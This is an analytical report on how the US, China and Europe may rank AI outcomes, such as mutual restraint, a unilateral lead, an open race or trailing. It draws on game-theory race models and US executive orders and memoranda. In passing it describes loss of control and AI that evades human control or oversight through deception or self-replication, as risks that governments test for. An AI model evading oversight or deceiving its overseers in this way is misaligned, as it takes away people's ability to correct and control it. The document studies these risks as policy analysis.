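# How the United States, China and Europe Rank AI Outcomes and Risks: The Evidence

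## How a government's ranking of AI outcomes can be inferred

Governments began to publish national strategies for artificial intelligence (AI) in the late 2010s. The United States, China and the European Union now fund the technology, regulate some of its uses and negotiate about it with one another. Companies build most frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time), but governments decide which chips can be imported or exported, which systems their armed forces buy and what safety rules, if any, companies must follow. Whether governments could agree to limit or slow AI development depends largely on what each wants. Their goals might include avoiding a catastrophe, relative advantage (being ahead of a rival, valued separately from AI's absolute benefits), economic growth, regime security (the survival and authority of a ruling party or political system, rather than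 the safety of the country) and technological sovereignty (the ability to run and develop AI without depending on a foreign government or company).

In late 2026 Washington and Beijing opened a dialogue on AI risks and continued to compete. Someone who thinks both governments fear a catastrophe will see the dialogue as a first step towards limits on AI, while someone who thinks both want to win will expect little from it. A government's preference ranking is the order in which it places possible outcomes from best to worst. Analysts cannot observe this ranking directly, so they must infer it from documents, speeches, laws, budgets, export decisions, votes, survey answers and officials' moves in crisis exercises.

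### Four outcomes, four games

Much of the analysis borrows from game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. In the simplest version two rival governments each either hold back on advanced AI or press ahead. Seen from one of the capitals, four things can happen:

- Mutual restraint: both governments limit or slow the development of advanced AI.
- Unilateral lead: this government presses ahead while its rival holds back.
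- Open race: neither government holds back.
- Trailing: this government holds back while its rival presses ahead.

"Holding back" could mean anything from a legally binding safety test to a halt on the largest training runs. Treating it as a yes-or-no choice is still useful, because the order in which a government ranks these four outcomes determines what kind of problem it has with its rival.

| Game | Order, best to worst | Prospect for cooperation |
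|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | unilateral lead > mutual restraint > open race > trailing | Both gain from a deal, and each gains more by cheating on it |
| Stag Hunt | mutual restraint > unilateral lead > open race > trailing | A deal holds while each trusts the other to keep it |
| Chicken | unilateral lead > mutual restraint > trailing > open race | Each would yield to avoid an open race, and each hopes the other yields first |
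| Deadlock | unilateral lead > open race > mutual restraint > trailing | There is no deal that both want |

In *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy* (1985), the political scientist Kenneth Oye applied these games to relations between states and gave two conditions under which negotiated cooperation matters. First, both governments must prefer mutual restraint to an open race, or an agreement offers no common gain. Second, each must prefer a unilateral lead to trailing, or each would hold back without a treaty. Prisoner's Dilemma, Stag Hunt and Chicken meet both conditions. Deadlock fails the first, and one government with Deadlock preferences is enough to prevent an agreement, however much the other wants it.

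In a Prisoner's Dilemma, a government does better by pressing ahead whatever its rival does, because it prefers a unilateral lead to mutual restraint and an open race to trailing. Promises alone therefore cannot sustain an agreement. The parties need inspection and penalties, or the expectation of repeated dealings in which cheating now would bring losses later. In a Stag Hunt, a government wants to match its rival. The name comes from hunters who can trap a stag only together, and each of whom will chase a rabbit if he doubts that the others will stay at their posts. Diplomacy in this case has to assure each side that the other will hold back. In Chicken, a government's best reply is the opposite of what its rival does, and an open race is an outcome both tried to avoid. Oye judged cooperation less likely in a Prisoner's Dilemma than in a Stag Hunt or in Chicken.

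He also passed on advice from R. Harrison Wagner, another scholar of international relations, that an observer of conflict should consider Deadlock before asking why two states failed to realise a common interest. Wagner argued in *The Theory of Games and the Problem of International Cooperation* that the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Stag Hunt are usually inadequate models of the problem scholars use them to explain. For AI, the advice is a useful check on the assumption that both governments would rather slow down. It is a starting point and not evidence in itself, because an observer would see an AI race under several of the orderings. Published models of that race also use different orderings. The payoffs in *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) and *Against racing to AGI* (2025) put mutual restraint first, while the round-by-round payoffs in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised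 AI Race Experiment* (2026) follow the Deadlock order.

### Words and choices

A government's stated preference is what it says it wants in documents, speeches or answers to questions. Its revealed preference is the one implied by choices that require it to give something up, such as spending, laws and concessions.

Many government statements are weak evidence because they are cheap talk, meaning that the speaker loses nothing by making them, whether or not they are true. In all four orderings, a government does better when its rival holds back. It gets a unilateral lead instead of an open race if it presses ahead, and mutual restraint instead of trailing if it also holds back. So a government of any type has a reason to urge restraint on others, and to promise restraint itself if that might persuade them. A speech in favour of global AI safety is about as consistent with Deadlock preferences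 as with Stag Hunt preferences.

In an October 2023 brief, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University described costly signals as statements or actions that will damage the sender politically, reputationally or financially if it backs down. One way to send such a signal is tying hands, where a government commits itself before an audience, for instance by voting in a multilateral body or publicly promising to test AI models. Another is sinking costs, where the government accepts the burden from the start, as with licensing and registration requirements for AI algorithms. The same statement can therefore be cheap talk in one country and a commitment in another, depending on whether anybody at home or abroad would penalize the government for dropping it.

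Choices seem to be firmer evidence of preferences, and for a long time economists treated them as the only evidence. The philosopher Beck (2024) recounts in *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory* that Paul Samuelson set out in 1938 to rid economics of unobservable quantities such as utility and to work from observed choices alone. On the strictest version of this view, saying that someone prefers X to Y means only that she would choose X in some circumstances in which Y is available.

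The condition that Y be available greatly limits what a government's choices on AI show about its ranking. If a government presses ahead while its rival does too, its only options were an open race and trailing, so its choice shows that it prefers the open race. That rules out Chicken, but not Prisoner's Dilemma, Stag Hunt or Deadlock, which all rank an open race above trailing. An observer could tell a Prisoner's Dilemma government from a Stag Hunt government by watching what it does when it is sure that its rival is holding back. To tell either from a Deadlock government, the observer would need to see how it answers a workable offer of mutual limits. Neither situation comes up often, so years of rising AI budgets on both sides can pass without revealing which of the three rankings a government holds.

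### Whose ranking?

No government is the single decision maker assumed so far. Hudson (2005), in *Foreign Policy Analysis*, objects to treating states as unitary rational actors and starts instead from the people who make decisions, alone and in groups. Moravcsik, in *Taking Preferences Seriously*, argues that a society's ideas, interests and institutions shape its state's preferences. If so, a ranking may change when a different coalition comes to power.

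Suppose that a country's technology regulator has the Stag Hunt ordering and drafts the AI law, while its defence ministry has the Deadlock ordering and makes the final decisions on chip exports. An analyst who reads the law will conclude that the government puts mutual restraint first, and one who studies the export rules will conclude that it would rather race. Each has correctly described one office's ranking but not the government's, and the government may not have one until its head has to choose between the two policies in a single decision. It helps to ask which office produced a piece of evidence and whether that office would have a say in an agreement on frontier AI.

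Companies also make a government's ranking harder to infer. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) describes exercises in which players produced races between companies alone, between state-backed companies, and directly between states. When companies race with little state involvement, the country is in an open race that its government may never have chosen. The absence of a law might reflect a preference for speed, but it might equally reflect a divided legislature, effective lobbying or a shortage of officials who understand the subject.

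Government documents need careful reading as evidence of priorities. Several ministries usually contribute to a national AI strategy, and the easiest way to settle a disagreement between growth and safety is to include both, which produces a list of unranked goals. Officials also write with voters, investors, allies and rival governments in mind, so what they write may not reflect their own ranking. The money, deadline or office with veto power attached to each goal is a better guide to its priority than the order of the headings. Even this shows only what the ministries could all accept in the year of publication, which is weaker evidence than what the leader would choose in a crisis.

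### Beliefs or values?

Even if a government were one mind, its ranking of outcomes would be hard to infer from its choices, because a choice depends on both values and beliefs, and an outsider sees only the choice. Beck illustrates this "argument from belief" with Sam, who eats a spoonful of wasabi because she thinks it is avocado cream. Anyone who concludes that Sam likes eating wasabi by the spoon would wrongly expect her to do it again. *Revealed preference, belief, and game theory* (Hausman 2000) argues that the notion of revealed preference is unclear and that economists should abandon it. Beck notes that the models of consumer choice in which the theory began avoid the problem by assuming that buyers have all the relevant information about what they are buying. That assumption is not reasonable for advanced AI, since even experts disagree widely about the probability of a disaster.

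An example with invented numbers shows how far the confusion can go. Imagine a government that is sure its rival will hold back, so that it chooses between a unilateral lead and mutual restraint. A lone lead that goes well is worth 100 to it, and mutual restraint is worth 70. Pressing ahead also carries a probability *p* of a catastrophe, whose value is some large negative number *C*. The expected value of racing is then

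(1 − *p*) × 100 + *p* × *C*.

Suppose government A values a catastrophe at −1000 and puts its probability at 2%, while government B values it at −200 and puts its probability at 8%. If racing without a catastrophe is worth 100 to each, the expected value of racing is 98 − 20 = 78 for A and 92 − 16 = 76 for B. Both figures exceed 70, the value of not racing, so both governments race, even though A considers a catastrophe five times as bad as B does. An observer who assumes that both share his own estimate of the risk will wrongly infer from their identical behaviour that they have identical values.

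The difference in values can show when beliefs change. Setting the value of racing equal to 70 and solving for *p* gives the break-even probability, 30 / (100 − *C*), above which a government prefers mutual restraint. This is 30/1100, or about 2.7%, for A and 30/300, or 10%, for B. If an alarming incident adds one percentage point to each government's estimate, A's rises to 3% and B's to 9%. Racing is then worth 67 to A, which switches to restraint, and its ordering changes from Prisoner's Dilemma to Stag Hunt (as long as it still prefers an open race to trailing). Racing is worth 73 to B, which keeps racing. If an international panel of scientists instead persuaded both governments that the true figure was 5%, racing would be worth 45 to A and 85 to B. Because their beliefs would be equal, their opposite choices would reveal the difference in values.

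The calculation simplifies real decisions by assuming that mutual restraint carries no risk, although a rival might cheat, and that officials weigh probabilities consistently. Even so, a government's response to new information about risk can reveal more about its ranking than its earlier policy does. Researchers can also ask officials separately how likely they think a catastrophe is and how much risk they would accept, as at least one survey on AI has done.

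A government's choice depends as much on its beliefs about its rival as on its beliefs about the technology. A government with the Stag Hunt ordering might value mutual restraint at 70, a unilateral lead at 60, an open race at 30 and trailing at 0 (these numbers are again invented). If it thinks its rival will hold back with probability *q*, holding back has an expected value of 70*q* and pressing ahead has an expected value of 60*q* + 30(1 − *q*), so holding back is better only when *q* is above 75%. At 70% confidence, a government that sincerely puts mutual restraint first will race, and its rival will see it racing.

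The psychologist Scott Plous believed that the United States and the Soviet Union were in a "Perceptual Dilemma". In this situation, each side prefers mutual arms reductions to every other outcome and wants above all to avoid disarming while the other arms, but believes that the other would most like to arm alone. These preferences and beliefs are coherent, and they would produce an arms race between two governments that both wanted to stop. The evidence in *The Nuclear Arms Race* (Plous, 1993) included a survey in which members of the Australian Parliament and the Israeli Knesset estimated the preferences of Soviet and US leaders. *Perceptual Illusions and Military Realities* (Plous, 1985) used survey data from the US Senate and from stand-ins for the Soviet political elite, together with both countries' declarations. This evidence doesn't settle what the leaders wanted, because the senators'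 answers are stated preferences and the Australian and Israeli legislators could report only how the superpowers looked to them.

### Misuse and loss of control

The example combined all the terrible outcomes into one number called "catastrophe". Official texts often group different dangers under the word "risk" in the same way, but misuse and loss of control need to be separated. Misuse is when people deliberately use AI to cause harm, for example through cyberattacks or biological weapons. Loss of control is when AI systems act outside human control and people cannot readily regain it.

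Experts on international security disagree about which AI dangers matter most. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, the political scientist James Fearon argues that the main threat to national security is likely to come from individuals and non-state groups that gain weapons of mass destruction and the means of mass subversion through AI. He doubts that AI will undo nuclear deterrence between the great powers. In the same collection, Miles Brundage worries about the AI race, which he thinks already drives companies to cut corners and risks ending in catastrophic accidents, misuse or violent conflict.

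Misuse and loss of control affect a government's ranking differently. A government that fears misuse can do a lot alone: it can restrict access to dangerous capabilities, protect the systems from theft and prosecute offenders. It may even conclude that the world is safer if it holds the most powerful systems and others do not. Fear of misuse is therefore compatible with ranking a unilateral lead first. Fear of losing control is harder to reconcile with that ranking, because the disaster could start in the government's own leading project. This fear is part of *p* in the example, and if it is large enough, mutual restraint ranks first. The two dangers overlap somewhat, since a hurried project might also leak its systems to terrorists. Still, a law against AI-assisted bioweapons is poor evidence that the government that passed it would slow the development of frontier AI.

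Two governments in Deadlock over the pace of development could still share an interest in keeping biological weapons out of the hands of small groups. Their cooperation on misuse would then be real, but it would not be a sign of coming mutual restraint. Two related concerns belong under neither heading. Fear that the rival state will use AI to gain military superiority is a concern about relative advantage. When officials call for "controllable" AI, they may mean the authorities' control over what a chatbot tells citizens, which is a matter of regime security.

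### Costs, audiences and the opposite ranking

Imperfect evidence can still favour one account over another, as O'Mahoney argues in his work on how scholars attribute reasons to political actors. He calls blanket scepticism too extreme a reaction to such evidence. To judge which account the evidence favours, an analyst has to assess a speech, a budget line and a move in a crisis exercise using the same questions.

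When a government spends money, angers a powerful industry or gives up an export market to pursue an outcome, the size of the sacrifice indicates the minimum value it places on that outcome. The analyst should also check what the government did not give up. For example, a strict safety law that exempts military systems gives up little in the area where a rival would most want to see restraint.

What a government says about its goals depends partly on its audience. Yoder (2026) argues in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining* that a state trying to calm a rival will exaggerate how compatible their goals are, while a state bargaining over a specific issue will exaggerate how far apart they are to win concessions. Washington and Beijing can be in both situations at once on different issues, so the same officials may overstate their good will on AI safety in one meeting and their resolve on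 chips in the next. Domestic audiences matter too. Yoder cites experiments in which publics punished leaders less for breaking assurances than for backing down from threats, or did not punish broken assurances at all. A public promise of restraint may therefore bind a leader less than a public threat.

The most demanding of the three tests is whether a government with the opposite ranking would have done the same. Yoder argues that a signal is credible only if sending it would harm a sender with different goals, whether or not it harms an honest one. Vast spending on computing power fails this test despite the expense, because a government that prefers mutual restraint but distrusts its rival would spend as well. Opening data centres to foreign inspectors comes closer to passing, because inspection would ruin a plan to race in secret and do much less harm to an honest government.

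A government that is behind in AI gains from a general slowdown almost regardless of how it ranks outcomes, so its call for a pause reveals less about its ranking than the same call from the government in front. Yoder describes a similar difficulty with China in the early 2000s. Its cooperation told American observers little, because a China with hostile long-term aims would also have had strong reasons to cooperate while it was weaker. According to *Trust, Cooperation, and the Tradeoffs of Reciprocity*, a state that faithfully returns every cooperative act also learns less about who is friendly, because it gives hostile states a strong incentive to cooperate too.

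Kydd's *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (2000) is more hopeful. In its model, states can reassure each other with costly signals if trustworthy states will run greater risks for mutual cooperation than untrustworthy ones will. Yoder replies that the available signals often expose even a well-meaning state to danger from its rival or third parties, so it may decline to send them. A government's refusal to slow down first is therefore weak evidence that it wants a race. Trailing is the worst outcome in three of the four games, including the Stag Hunt, so even a government that would gladly sign a verified mutual limit has good reason to refuse to go first.

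## What models of the AI race assume governments want

Inferring how each government ranks outcomes is difficult, so researchers who model the race between the United States and China assume a ranking. They give every outcome a payoff and calculate which choices would be stable. The claim that the AI race is a Prisoner's Dilemma therefore depends on the assumed payoffs, and it applies to Washington and Beijing only to the extent that those payoffs match the governments' preferences. The published models use very different payoffs, most of them supported by little evidence about officials' views.

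### The prize against the risk

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, model two countries for RAND, an American research organisation. Each develops artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can substitute for human thinking on most economic and military tasks, at either a baseline or an accelerated pace. The first to succeed receives *A* and the other receives *B*. If either country accelerates, both lose *c*, which represents the harm from misuse, loss of control and war between great powers. If only one country accelerates, the other has a chance *x*, below one half, of succeeding first.

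Accelerating against a cautious rival raises a country's chance of arriving first by 0.5 − *x*, so the expected gain is (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*). The countries are in a Prisoner's Dilemma if this gain exceeds *c*, and in what Abraham and colleagues call a coordination game, which has the Stag Hunt ordering, if it is smaller. With invented values of 100 for *A*, 40 for *B* and 30% for *x*, the gain is 0.2 × 60 = 12, which a 2% chance of a catastrophe valued at −600 would cancel.

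Abraham and colleagues don't estimate *A*, *B* or *c* for any real government. To show that the prize is attractive, they cite forecasts of AI's economic value and the White House's July 2025 AI action plan, which stresses national leadership. They assume that both countries have the same payoffs and perceive the same risk, and acknowledge that changing either assumption could change the strategies. Their setup also rules out Deadlock. Mutual restraint is worth 0.5*A* + 0.5*B* to each country and an open race is worth the same minus *c*, so both governments prefer mutual restraint for any positive *c*.

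In a second version, the countries choose again in every round until AGI arrives and benefit from ordinary AI progress in the meantime. Restraint is easier to sustain if AGI seems distant and if steady development brings greater benefits before then than hurried development does.

RAND's other model, in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), is less favorable to cooperation. It begins with a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma between the United States and China. Mutual cooperation brings the highest economic growth, but in equilibrium each country sabotages the other. As in any Prisoner's Dilemma, each government most wants to be the only saboteur and least wants to be the only victim. Repeated play can support cooperation in Abraham and colleagues' model, but in Root's it makes competition worse, as do "wonder weapons" from AGI breakthroughs and the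 possibility of preemptive strikes. Conditions for cooperation could appear only after Root adds cumulative risks such as misuse, proliferation and misalignment (AI that pursues goals its makers did not intend). Even then, the cooperation supports nonproliferation, which need not slow the race.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, also expect sabotage, but they think the threat of it could keep the peace. They expect rivals to answer any state's bid for AI dominance with preventive sabotage, as nuclear powers would answer a nuclear attack. The threat deters only if each government would rather risk escalation than let the other win, and the other believes this. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, by a RAND author, replies that the threat is not credible.

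### Putting survival first

*The Manhattan Trap*, by Katzke and Futerman, treats the race to superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability in nearly every field) as a "trust dilemma", another name for the Stag Hunt. Following the ordering in the text, mutual restraint is worth 10 to each state, a unilateral lead 2, an open race 1 and trailing 0. But the printed payoff table, read as usual with the row player's number first, gives the 2 to the state that holds back alone. Restraint would then be the better choice whatever the other state did, so two entries appear to be swapped.

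With the ordering in the text, a state that expects its rival to hold back with probability *q* gets 10*q* from restraint and 1 + *q* from racing, so it should hold back whenever *q* is above one in nine, or about 11%. Katzke and Futerman conclude that verification could be far from perfect and still support an agreement. They add that their analysis holds even if states only mildly prefer restraint. A mild preference keeps mutual restraint stable but requires far more trust. If mutual restraint were worth 2.2 instead of 10, *q* would have to be above about 83%.

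The 10 follows from two assumptions that Katzke and Futerman do not defend. The first is that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, even over nuclear powers, and the second is that states understand this, act rationally and put their own survival first. If both hold, a race would invite a preemptive attack, make loss of control more likely and give whoever ran the winning project enormous power at home. This is a strong reply to advocates of racing, who make the same assumptions, but a weaker description of governments, because officials may not share them. Katzke and Futerman themselves thought in late 2024 that the dominant American view favoured a general technological lead over China, which is a different goal from being first to superintelligence. According to the Center for a New American Security in Washington (CNAS 2026), building AGI would not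 automatically bring geopolitical dominance, because a state would still have to turn the technology into wealth and power.

*The Manhattan Trap* gives an example of how governments that put survival first can also end up in a race. The United States sees a 10% chance of losing control of its own superintelligence if it builds one. If it holds back, it sees a 20% chance that China will build one. That would lead to either loss of control or Chinese military dominance, which the United States considers equally bad, so it builds. The conclusion depends on that equal weighting. If a Chinese project carried the same 10% risk of loss of control, the United States would do better to hold back once it considered loss of control more than 2.25 times as bad as Chinese dominance. Even with equal weighting, it would hold back if it put the chance of a Chinese project below 10%.

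*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 essay by a philosophy teacher, argues that the race becomes a Stag Hunt rather than a Prisoner's Dilemma when the probability of catastrophe exceeds *W* / (*W* + *D*), where *W* is the value of winning and *D* is the harm from a catastrophe. The threshold is 50% if *W* and *D* are equal, 10% if *D* is nine times *W*, and 1% if *D* is 99 times *W*. The harm from losing to a rival does not affect the threshold, because the model assumes that a state that builds while the other pauses is certain to win. It does affect how much a state must trust its rival before pausing. If losing hurts less than winning helps and the risk is very low, the game is instead Deadlock, in which both states prefer an open race to a mutual pause.

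The essay relies mainly on the heads of AI companies for evidence that decision-makers fear catastrophe. Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk have each put the probability of catastrophe at 10% or more. The essay's only evidence about governments is a mention of loss of control in a speech by Xi Jinping, which its author is unsure how to interpret. The executives' estimates might show that their companies would welcome a treaty, but governments would have to sign it.

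### When a moratorium would be stable

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a 2026 preprint by Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, models when self-interest would lead two states to pause work on superintelligence. A safe win is worth 1, and a safe loss is worth 1 − *W*, where *W* is the winner's advantage on a scale from 0 to 1. Both states lose *C* in a catastrophe, and *C* can be larger than 1. Racing makes a state more likely to win, but if a racing state wins, there is a 15% chance of catastrophe. A state that pauses creates no such risk. The model also includes the capability gap between the states and a measure of technological uncertainty, σ. When σ is low, even a small lead nearly decides the contest.

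These quantities produce four "strategic worlds". In Preemption, racing is the only stable outcome. In Trust, both states racing and both pausing are stable, so each must be confident in the other. Pausing is the only stable outcome in Safe Harmony. In Subversion the state in front pauses and the one behind races. Applying the paper's formulas to two evenly matched states gives these boundaries:

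| Assumptions | Preemption if *C* is below | Safe Harmony if *C* is above |
|---|---|---|
| *W* = 1, σ = 0.1, 15% risk | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Winner's advantage cut to 0.7 | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| Uncertainty doubled to 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| Risk cut to 5% | 2.9 | 5.2 |
| Risk cut to 1% | 3.8 | 4.2 |

Trust is the range between the two figures in each row. In the first row, a moratorium can be stable once both governments consider a catastrophe more than 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good. Cutting the risk to 1% raises that threshold only to 3.8, while the essay's formula requires 99 at the same risk. The thresholds differ because the essay assumes that a state racing alone is certain to win, whereas in Roussel and colleagues' model a single number sets both the danger and the extra speed, so a race with little danger also brings little advantage. Neither assumption is based on evidence of what officials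 expect to gain.

Subversion needs a large capability gap. If the leader would win 90% of the time when both states made the same choice, and the other values are those in the first row, the leader pauses and the laggard races for any *C* between about 1.0 and 3.7. So an American government with a long lead could have good reason to pause and still be unable to persuade China to follow. Deadlock is impossible here too, because each state's odds of winning are the same whether both race or both pause, and racing adds risk.

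Roussel and colleagues argue that governments are coming to expect greater harm from losing control. They cite expert statements, opinion polls (in one, 61% of Americans saw risks to humanity), President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI safety and the safety institutes that followed the Bletchley Park summit. Their evidence on government action dates from 2023 and 2024, before the action plan that Abraham and colleagues cite. A government also gives up far less by creating an institute to test AI models than it would under a moratorium, so the institutes are weak evidence about *C*. Two of the Roussel paper's authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which published a call to prohibit developing superintelligence in October 2025.

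### Where assumptions replace evidence

The 15% risk comes from surveys of AI researchers. In one survey of more than 2,700, between 38% and 51% of respondents saw at least a 10% chance of disasters as bad as extinction, and median estimates for extinction itself are often about 5%. Roussel and colleagues call 15% an evidence-based estimate but concede that the surveys are very uncertain. But a model of what governments will choose needs the probability that officials believe, and officials may never have seen these surveys or may discount them. The model's 15% is also only the risk added by racing, while the researchers were forecasting the overall risk.

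Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, study whether two powers would keep an agreement verified by devices built into AI chips. They use the same survey of more than 2,700 researchers to justify assuming a catastrophe risk of at least 10%. In their model, keeping the agreement is worth 1, winning a race after cheating is worth at most 1.5, and losing or catastrophe is worth 0. With a 10% risk and a win worth 1.5, cheating is worthwhile only if the cheater has more than a 74% chance of winning. If winning is worth 2, that threshold drops to 56%, and cheating becomes very tempting.

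They concede that treating defeat and catastrophe as equally bad is probably unrealistic, since states would likely rather be conquered by other people than destroyed by AI. The assumption makes agreements look safer than they would be. If defeat were worth half as much as the agreement, a 61% chance of winning would be enough to justify cheating. They set the value of winning at 1.5 as a compromise between governments that care little for further gains and governments that value territory and resources in proportion to their size, for which winning might be worth between 2 and 10. If winning were worth 3 and the risk of catastrophe were 10%, an evenly matched race would be worth 1.35, more than the agreement, and both governments would be in Deadlock.

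In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) considers how NATO members and China might end an agreed cap on the computing power used to train AI. He assumes that the signatories fear AI about as much as states feared nuclear war in the 1960s. He gives two reasons: leading AI figures from the United States and China signed a 2023 statement on extinction risk, though not on behalf of governments, and states willing to negotiate such a cap would probably share the fear. He notes that signatories less convinced of the danger would care more about keeping their sovereignty. His assumption is reasonable for designing a treaty, but an analyst would need to establish that governments have this fear before expecting them to negotiate. Aarne and Petrie similarly set aside low-risk cases because governments would then have little interest in an agreement.

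### The facts in dispute

The models disagree, or make untested assumptions, about the following facts:

- How much a government would gain by pressing ahead alone. *The Manhattan Trap* values a unilateral lead at a fifth of mutual restraint. In Aarne and Petrie's model a certain victory, after allowing for a 10% risk of catastrophe, is worth 1.35 times as much as the agreement.
- How officials compare defeat by a rival with a catastrophe that harms everyone. Some models count them as equal, while Roussel and colleagues let catastrophe be many times worse.
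- How likely officials think a catastrophe is, and how much of that risk they think a slower pace would remove.
- Whether officials expect the first country to reach AGI or superintelligence to gain lasting dominance. CNAS doubts that it would do so automatically.
- Whether Beijing is running the same race. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) finds that only Washington appears to promote the idea of a race to superintelligence. Abraham and colleagues note evidence that China may care more about spreading AI through its economy, yet their model gives both countries the same payoffs.
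- Whether either government would sabotage the other's AI projects at the risk of war, and whether each believes that the other would.
- Whether either government prefers an open race to any mutual limit. Abraham and colleagues, Roussel and colleagues and *The Manhattan Trap* all exclude this by construction.

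## United States strategy documents, 2019 to 2026

The race models assume what the US government wants, but presidents have also stated it, mostly in executive orders and national security memoranda. An executive order is a president's written instruction to federal agencies. It binds them at once, and the next president can revoke it just as quickly. The opening paragraphs, in which a president praises leadership or warns of danger, commit the government to almost nothing. The tasks that follow are firmer evidence of what a president wants, because each gives a named office work to finish by a deadline, and a few impose duties on companies.

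Four features of each document help show how the United States ranks AI outcomes and risks: its first stated goal, the risks it lists, whether those risks include loss of control, and its instructions to agencies.

### From leadership to the largest possible lead

Donald Trump signed Executive Order 13859, *Maintaining American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*, on 11 February 2019. He promised economic growth in its first sentence. The order's policy is to sustain and enhance American leadership in AI research and deployment. Trump called this leadership "of paramount importance" to economic and national security. He listed the risks that rivals would acquire American technology, that malicious actors would attack AI systems, and that the public would lose its privacy or its trust in AI.

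The order does not mention loss of control, but that omission means little because the general-purpose systems that later worried officials did not yet exist in 2019. OpenAI announced GPT-2, an early text generator, on the day the Federal Register printed the order.

The 2019 executive order on AI told research agencies to make AI a priority and budget an "appropriate" amount for it, without specifying a figure. It gave the Office of Management and Budget, which oversees agencies' spending and rules, 180 days to write guidance on AI regulation that considered ways to reduce barriers to AI's use. The national security adviser had 120 days to produce a plan, classified if necessary, to protect the American advantage against "strategic competitors and adversarial nations". The order thus already treated advantage over rivals as a separate goal from economic growth.

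Congress set up the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, whose 15 members were technologists, security professionals, executives and academics. The *Chair and Vice Chair Letter* introducing its 2021 final report warned that America was "not prepared to defend or compete in the AI era". The *Final Report Executive Summary* adds that the government was neither organising nor investing to win against "a committed competitor". According to Digital Watch's *US National Security Commission on AI releases final report*, the proposed strategy had two parts, defending America and winning the technology competition, with the aim of being "AI-ready by 2025".

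The commission also considered safety. The contents page of its *Draft Final Report* (2021) lists a chapter on autonomous weapons and the risks of AI-enabled warfare, and another on "justified confidence" in AI systems. Both treat machine failure as a military problem. The commission could only make recommendations, so the report is evidence of a bipartisan elite's priorities, not a president's.

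The phrase that people now quote most often as proof of American intentions, "as large of a lead as possible", comes from a September 2022 speech by Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser. He was addressing the Special Competitive Studies Project, a group that carried on the commission's work. Sullivan said the United States had long used a "sliding scale" for export controls, under which it needed to stay only a couple of generations ahead (Sullivan, 2022, *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*). He said this approach no longer suited the times and that the country had to keep the largest possible lead in foundational technologies "such as advanced logic and memory chips".

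Sullivan's sentence is about chips. His speech mentions AI elsewhere, as one of several computing technologies in a list that also includes biotechnology and clean energy. But frontier AI runs on chips, so the change he described, from seeking a two-generation lead to seeking the largest possible lead, matters for a ranking of AI outcomes. A government with the earlier goal could stop once it was two generations ahead and might then trade further gains for an agreement, but the new goal has no such stopping point. The United States introduced chip controls within weeks of the speech.

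Sullivan didn't say in the speech why he wanted the lead. He warned of theft, hostile investment and a rival willing to spend "nearly limitless resources" to overtake the United States, but named no danger from AI itself. A large lead could equally help a government that intends to race to the end or one that wants room to be careful without falling behind.

In a later interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, Sullivan described the Biden approach as "compete like hell" while managing the competition intensively to prevent conflict between the two states. Such a policy restrains how the rivals behave towards each other but does not limit the pace of AI development.

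### Safety comes first on the list

On 30 October 2023 Biden signed Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*. The first of its eight principles is that AI must be safe and secure. The second covers American leadership, innovation and competition. The risks listed in the opening section include fraud, discrimination, disinformation, lost jobs, weakened competition and threats to national security.

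Biden's order applies special rules to "dual-use foundation models", which it defines as large general-purpose models that could seriously endanger security, the economy or public health. The definition gives three examples of such danger: helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, enabling powerful cyberattacks, and allowing "the evasion of human control or oversight through means of deception or obfuscation". The first two are misuse. The third is close to loss of control, although a person could also use a deceptive model to escape oversight.

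The order gave this definition legal force. Using the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the president direct industry for national defence, Biden told the Commerce Department to require reports from companies. They had to disclose:

- their plans for training such models
- how they protected the models' weights, the learned numbers that make a model work
- the results of their safety tests, which at first had to cover biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, influence on real or virtual events, and "the possibility for self-replication or propagation"

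Until officials set better criteria, the reporting duty applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences. Owners of very large computing clusters also had to report them.

The reporting rules did not require companies to pause training at any level of danger or to obtain a licence. A government would want the reported information as much in a Prisoner's Dilemma as in a Stag Hunt, since in both it needs to know what its own companies are building. The order's last principle came closer to mutual restraint. In it, Biden promised to promote safety principles "with other nations, including our competitors", though a government can make that promise without giving up much.

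Biden's national security staff wrote the companion document, the White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), or NSM-25. Its first objective is that the United States "must lead the world's development of safe, secure, and trustworthy AI", which doesn't show whether leadership or safety would take priority if they conflicted. NSM-25 is clearer elsewhere, warning that the government risked "losing ground to strategic competitors" if it moved too slowly, and that competitors might soon devote resources that American developers could not match.

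NSM-25 also covered misuse, accidents and harm "without malicious intent". It made the AI Safety Institute, a small testing body in the Commerce Department, the main contact for AI developers and asked it to lead voluntary tests of frontier models before release. The tests were to cover cybersecurity, biosecurity, chemical weapons and "system autonomy", which was the closest the memorandum came to addressing loss of control. It gave more detailed orders on visas for foreign experts, faster permits for data centres, and protecting American AI companies from espionage. Under its third objective, international governance, it said that technological preeminence would not be the only measure of American success.

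Biden's staff reconciled the memorandum's two themes by arguing that American technological leadership lets "like-minded entities" work together to reduce the risks of misuse and accidents. By that reasoning, a government can take AI risk very seriously and still prefer a unilateral lead to mutual restraint, although the argument applies better to misuse than to loss of control.

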